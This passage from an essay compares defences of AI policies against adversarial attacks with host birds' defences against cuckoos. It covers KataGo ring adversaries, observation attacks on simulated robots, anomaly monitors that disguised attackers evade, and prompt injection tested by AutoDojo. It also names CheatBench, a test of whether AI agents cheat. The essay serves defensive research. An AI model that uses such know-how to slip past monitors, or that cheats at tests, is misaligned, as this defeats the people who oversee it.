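After nine rounds of defence, KataGo was worse at normal Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended network beat it in 66% of games. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, measured the same kind of loss in four simulated robots. They compared standard training with training against the strongest attacker that could alter the robot's observations. If the worst attack occurs in a share s of runs, robust training pays on average when:

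s > normal score lost / (normal score lost + attacked score gained)

The last column applies this formula to their results:

| Robot | Normal score: standard, robust | Score under worst attack: standard, robust | Robust training pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081, 2,101 | 79, 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker | 4,662, 2,095 | 336, 1,270 | 73% |
| Half-cheetah | 5,048, 1,412 | −213, 1,079 | 74% |
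| Ant | 5,381, 1,709 | −3,107, 1,648 | 44% |

By this measure, the defence does more harm than good unless attacks are extremely common. A reed warbler does better by rejecting well-matched eggs once cuckoos parasitise about 19% of nests, but these robots would benefit from the defence only if the attack rate were two to four times as high. A developer who left them undefended would resemble a host that, under the equilibrium hypothesis, accepts parasites because rejecting them would do it more harm.

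There are two reasons not to take these percentages too literally. Lost points understate the harm done when a robot falls on somebody. The attack rate also depends on the defence, because attackers will seek out a policy they know to be weak.

The loss may not be inevitable either. Earlier theoretical work had shown that if the alterations never change which action is best, a policy that is best in normal use can also be the most robust one. Li, Lv and their co-authors argue that training fails to find this policy because a very strong attacker leaves the robot stuck with safe but poor behaviour that no small change improves. Their method, which adjusts the attacker's strength during training, did consistently better than always using the strongest attacker. Go should also allow a policy to be both strong and robust, since misjudging rings gains a player nothing in ordinary games. The hardened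 KataGo's weaker play therefore looks like the result of a flaw in the training method.

### Counterparts of egg signatures

Developers could imitate the drongos' egg signatures by giving each customer a slightly different policy, so that an attack trained on one policy would fail on the others.

The original ring adversary won very few games against other Go programs, which is some indirect evidence for this idea. But the policies would need to have different weaknesses. The adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against the May 2024 KataGo also beat older versions from the same training run, so a mixture of recent versions would offer little protection.

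Variety would at least make attacks more expensive. With the stakes used earlier, $10 for a win and $1 for a loss, an attacker who wins 75% of games earns an average of $7.25 per game and recovers the $3,500 cost of the larger-ring attack after about 485 games. If every customer's policy required its own retrained adversary, the attacker would need that many games against each customer to break even, so a small customer might not be worth attacking.

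A cuckoo can't train against one particular drongo, though. Its genes determine how its egg looks, and it can't change the egg's appearance if the match is poor. An attacker with a private copy of a policy can practise against that copy millions of times. Variety therefore protects a policy mainly if attackers can't obtain or closely imitate the copy they want to beat.

Making each policy act partly at random can also help, but only if the probabilities are right. In an example from Lauffer and colleagues, a player chooses between two moves, each of which suits a different kind of partner. If the player always makes the same move, an adversary can choose the partner that move doesn't suit. Choosing each move half the time guarantees an average score of at least 0.5 with any sensible partner. The robots that fell over in front of collapsed opponents also chose their actions partly at random,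 but this didn't protect them because the adversary could learn the probabilities.

### Counterparts of thresholds and checks

For a learned policy, the equivalent of a host's acceptance threshold would be an alarm that goes off when a situation looks too unusual. The runner's network showed very improbable activity when it faced the adversary, so a monitor could have detected this and switched the runner to a simpler policy. Like a host, the monitor would sometimes reject something genuine, and its threshold should depend on how common attacks are.

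Attackers can also learn to look normal. Liu and colleagues trained sumo adversaries that followed an ordinary wrestler's policy 80% of the time and a harmful one the other 20%. These adversaries won as often as an unrestricted one, but produced situations much closer to those in a normal match. As with egg mimicry, this resemblance means that a stricter detection threshold mostly causes false alarms.

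Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on how much harm such a partly disguised attacker can do. If it controls a share ε of its agent's moves, the victim's total reward changes by at most:

2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor for later rewards, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 and the limit is 20,000ε, so the limit guarantees nothing unless the attacker controls less than 0.5% of the moves.

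A policy can catch some attacks by using more computation to check before it acts. With more search, KataGo almost completely defeated the two newer adversaries, but the strongest ring adversaries still won many games. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo needed more search to beat these adversaries than to beat a copy of itself, although they are terrible players.

Checking where something came from may work better than checking how it looks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests how well language-model agents can be protected from prompt injection. Its attacker keeps rewriting the planted instruction until it gets past whatever defence is in place. If developers retrain a detector on the rewritten attacks, the attacker runs the same process again. The two defences that held up best restricted where each input to a tool could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, a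 payment agent might accept an account number from its user but never from a web page.

Reed warblers use a similar rule when they reject even a well-matched egg that appears before they have started laying, so a better colour match can't help a cuckoo that lays too early. But the rule works only when the source alone is enough to decide. A shopping agent has to read sellers' descriptions to choose a product, so it can't ignore everything that sellers write. Verifying identity has the same limitation, because a verified seller can still exaggerate. *AutoDojo* offers only indirect support for identity checks, because it concerns where data comes from, not whether a trading partner is honest.

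### Rehearsing attacks that nobody has made yet

Developers can practise defending an agent against attacks that don't exist yet, which host birds can't do with parasites. Huang and colleagues tried generated bargaining tactics on coffee sellers partly for this purpose. Developers often start by adding rules to an agent's instructions, such as "reject suspicious requests", but Huang and colleagues expect such rules to work only on attacks that their writer can imagine. When a language model was asked for tactics without an unrelated article to start from, it mostly produced standard moves that the sellers already resisted.

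So far this method can find weaknesses but has not been shown to fix them. Huang and colleagues left it to later work to test whether agents can learn to resist the tactics. KataGo's history suggests that developers should test such a defence by training the agent on tactics from some articles, checking it on tactics from others, and then letting a new attacker adapt to the result. An agent that resists only the tactics it was trained on might have learned to distrust particular proposals, such as coffee treaties, and nothing else.

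### Frozen copies and shared patches

Developers could keep updating a policy while an attacker is trying to learn how to beat it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind but didn't test any. A policy that keeps learning from whoever it meets could learn the wrong lesson from an attacker, which is the problem Lotem described in cuckoo hosts.

Developers have a large advantage over evolution because a patch can reach every copy of a policy at once. If a drongo lays eggs that no cuckoo can match, only her descendants benefit, and the trait takes generations to spread. When one KataGo player reported a new kind of ring, Wu could add it to the training of a network that players would download. Once someone notices an attack on one copy, developers can therefore protect all the others whose owners install the update.

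Owners of a learned policy don't always want the newest version. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, has them play Go against a recent release of KataGo's software running a fixed network of the older type that Tseng and colleagues attacked. Keeping the network fixed makes the results comparable over time, which is a good reason to do it, but the network then misses every later patch.

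A shared patch can also give every copy a new weakness. The rule against passing did this when it let another adversary trap KataGo in standoffs. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar development in robot software. AI coding agents took turns attacking and defending a simulated self-driving car and a walking robot for eight generations. In the fifth and sixth generations of the walking robot's contest, the attackers shifted towards attacking the new defence itself. There was only one run for each robot, so this may not be typical. But a defence that developers install in every copy is an attractive target, because anyone who defeats it once can try the same method on all of them.
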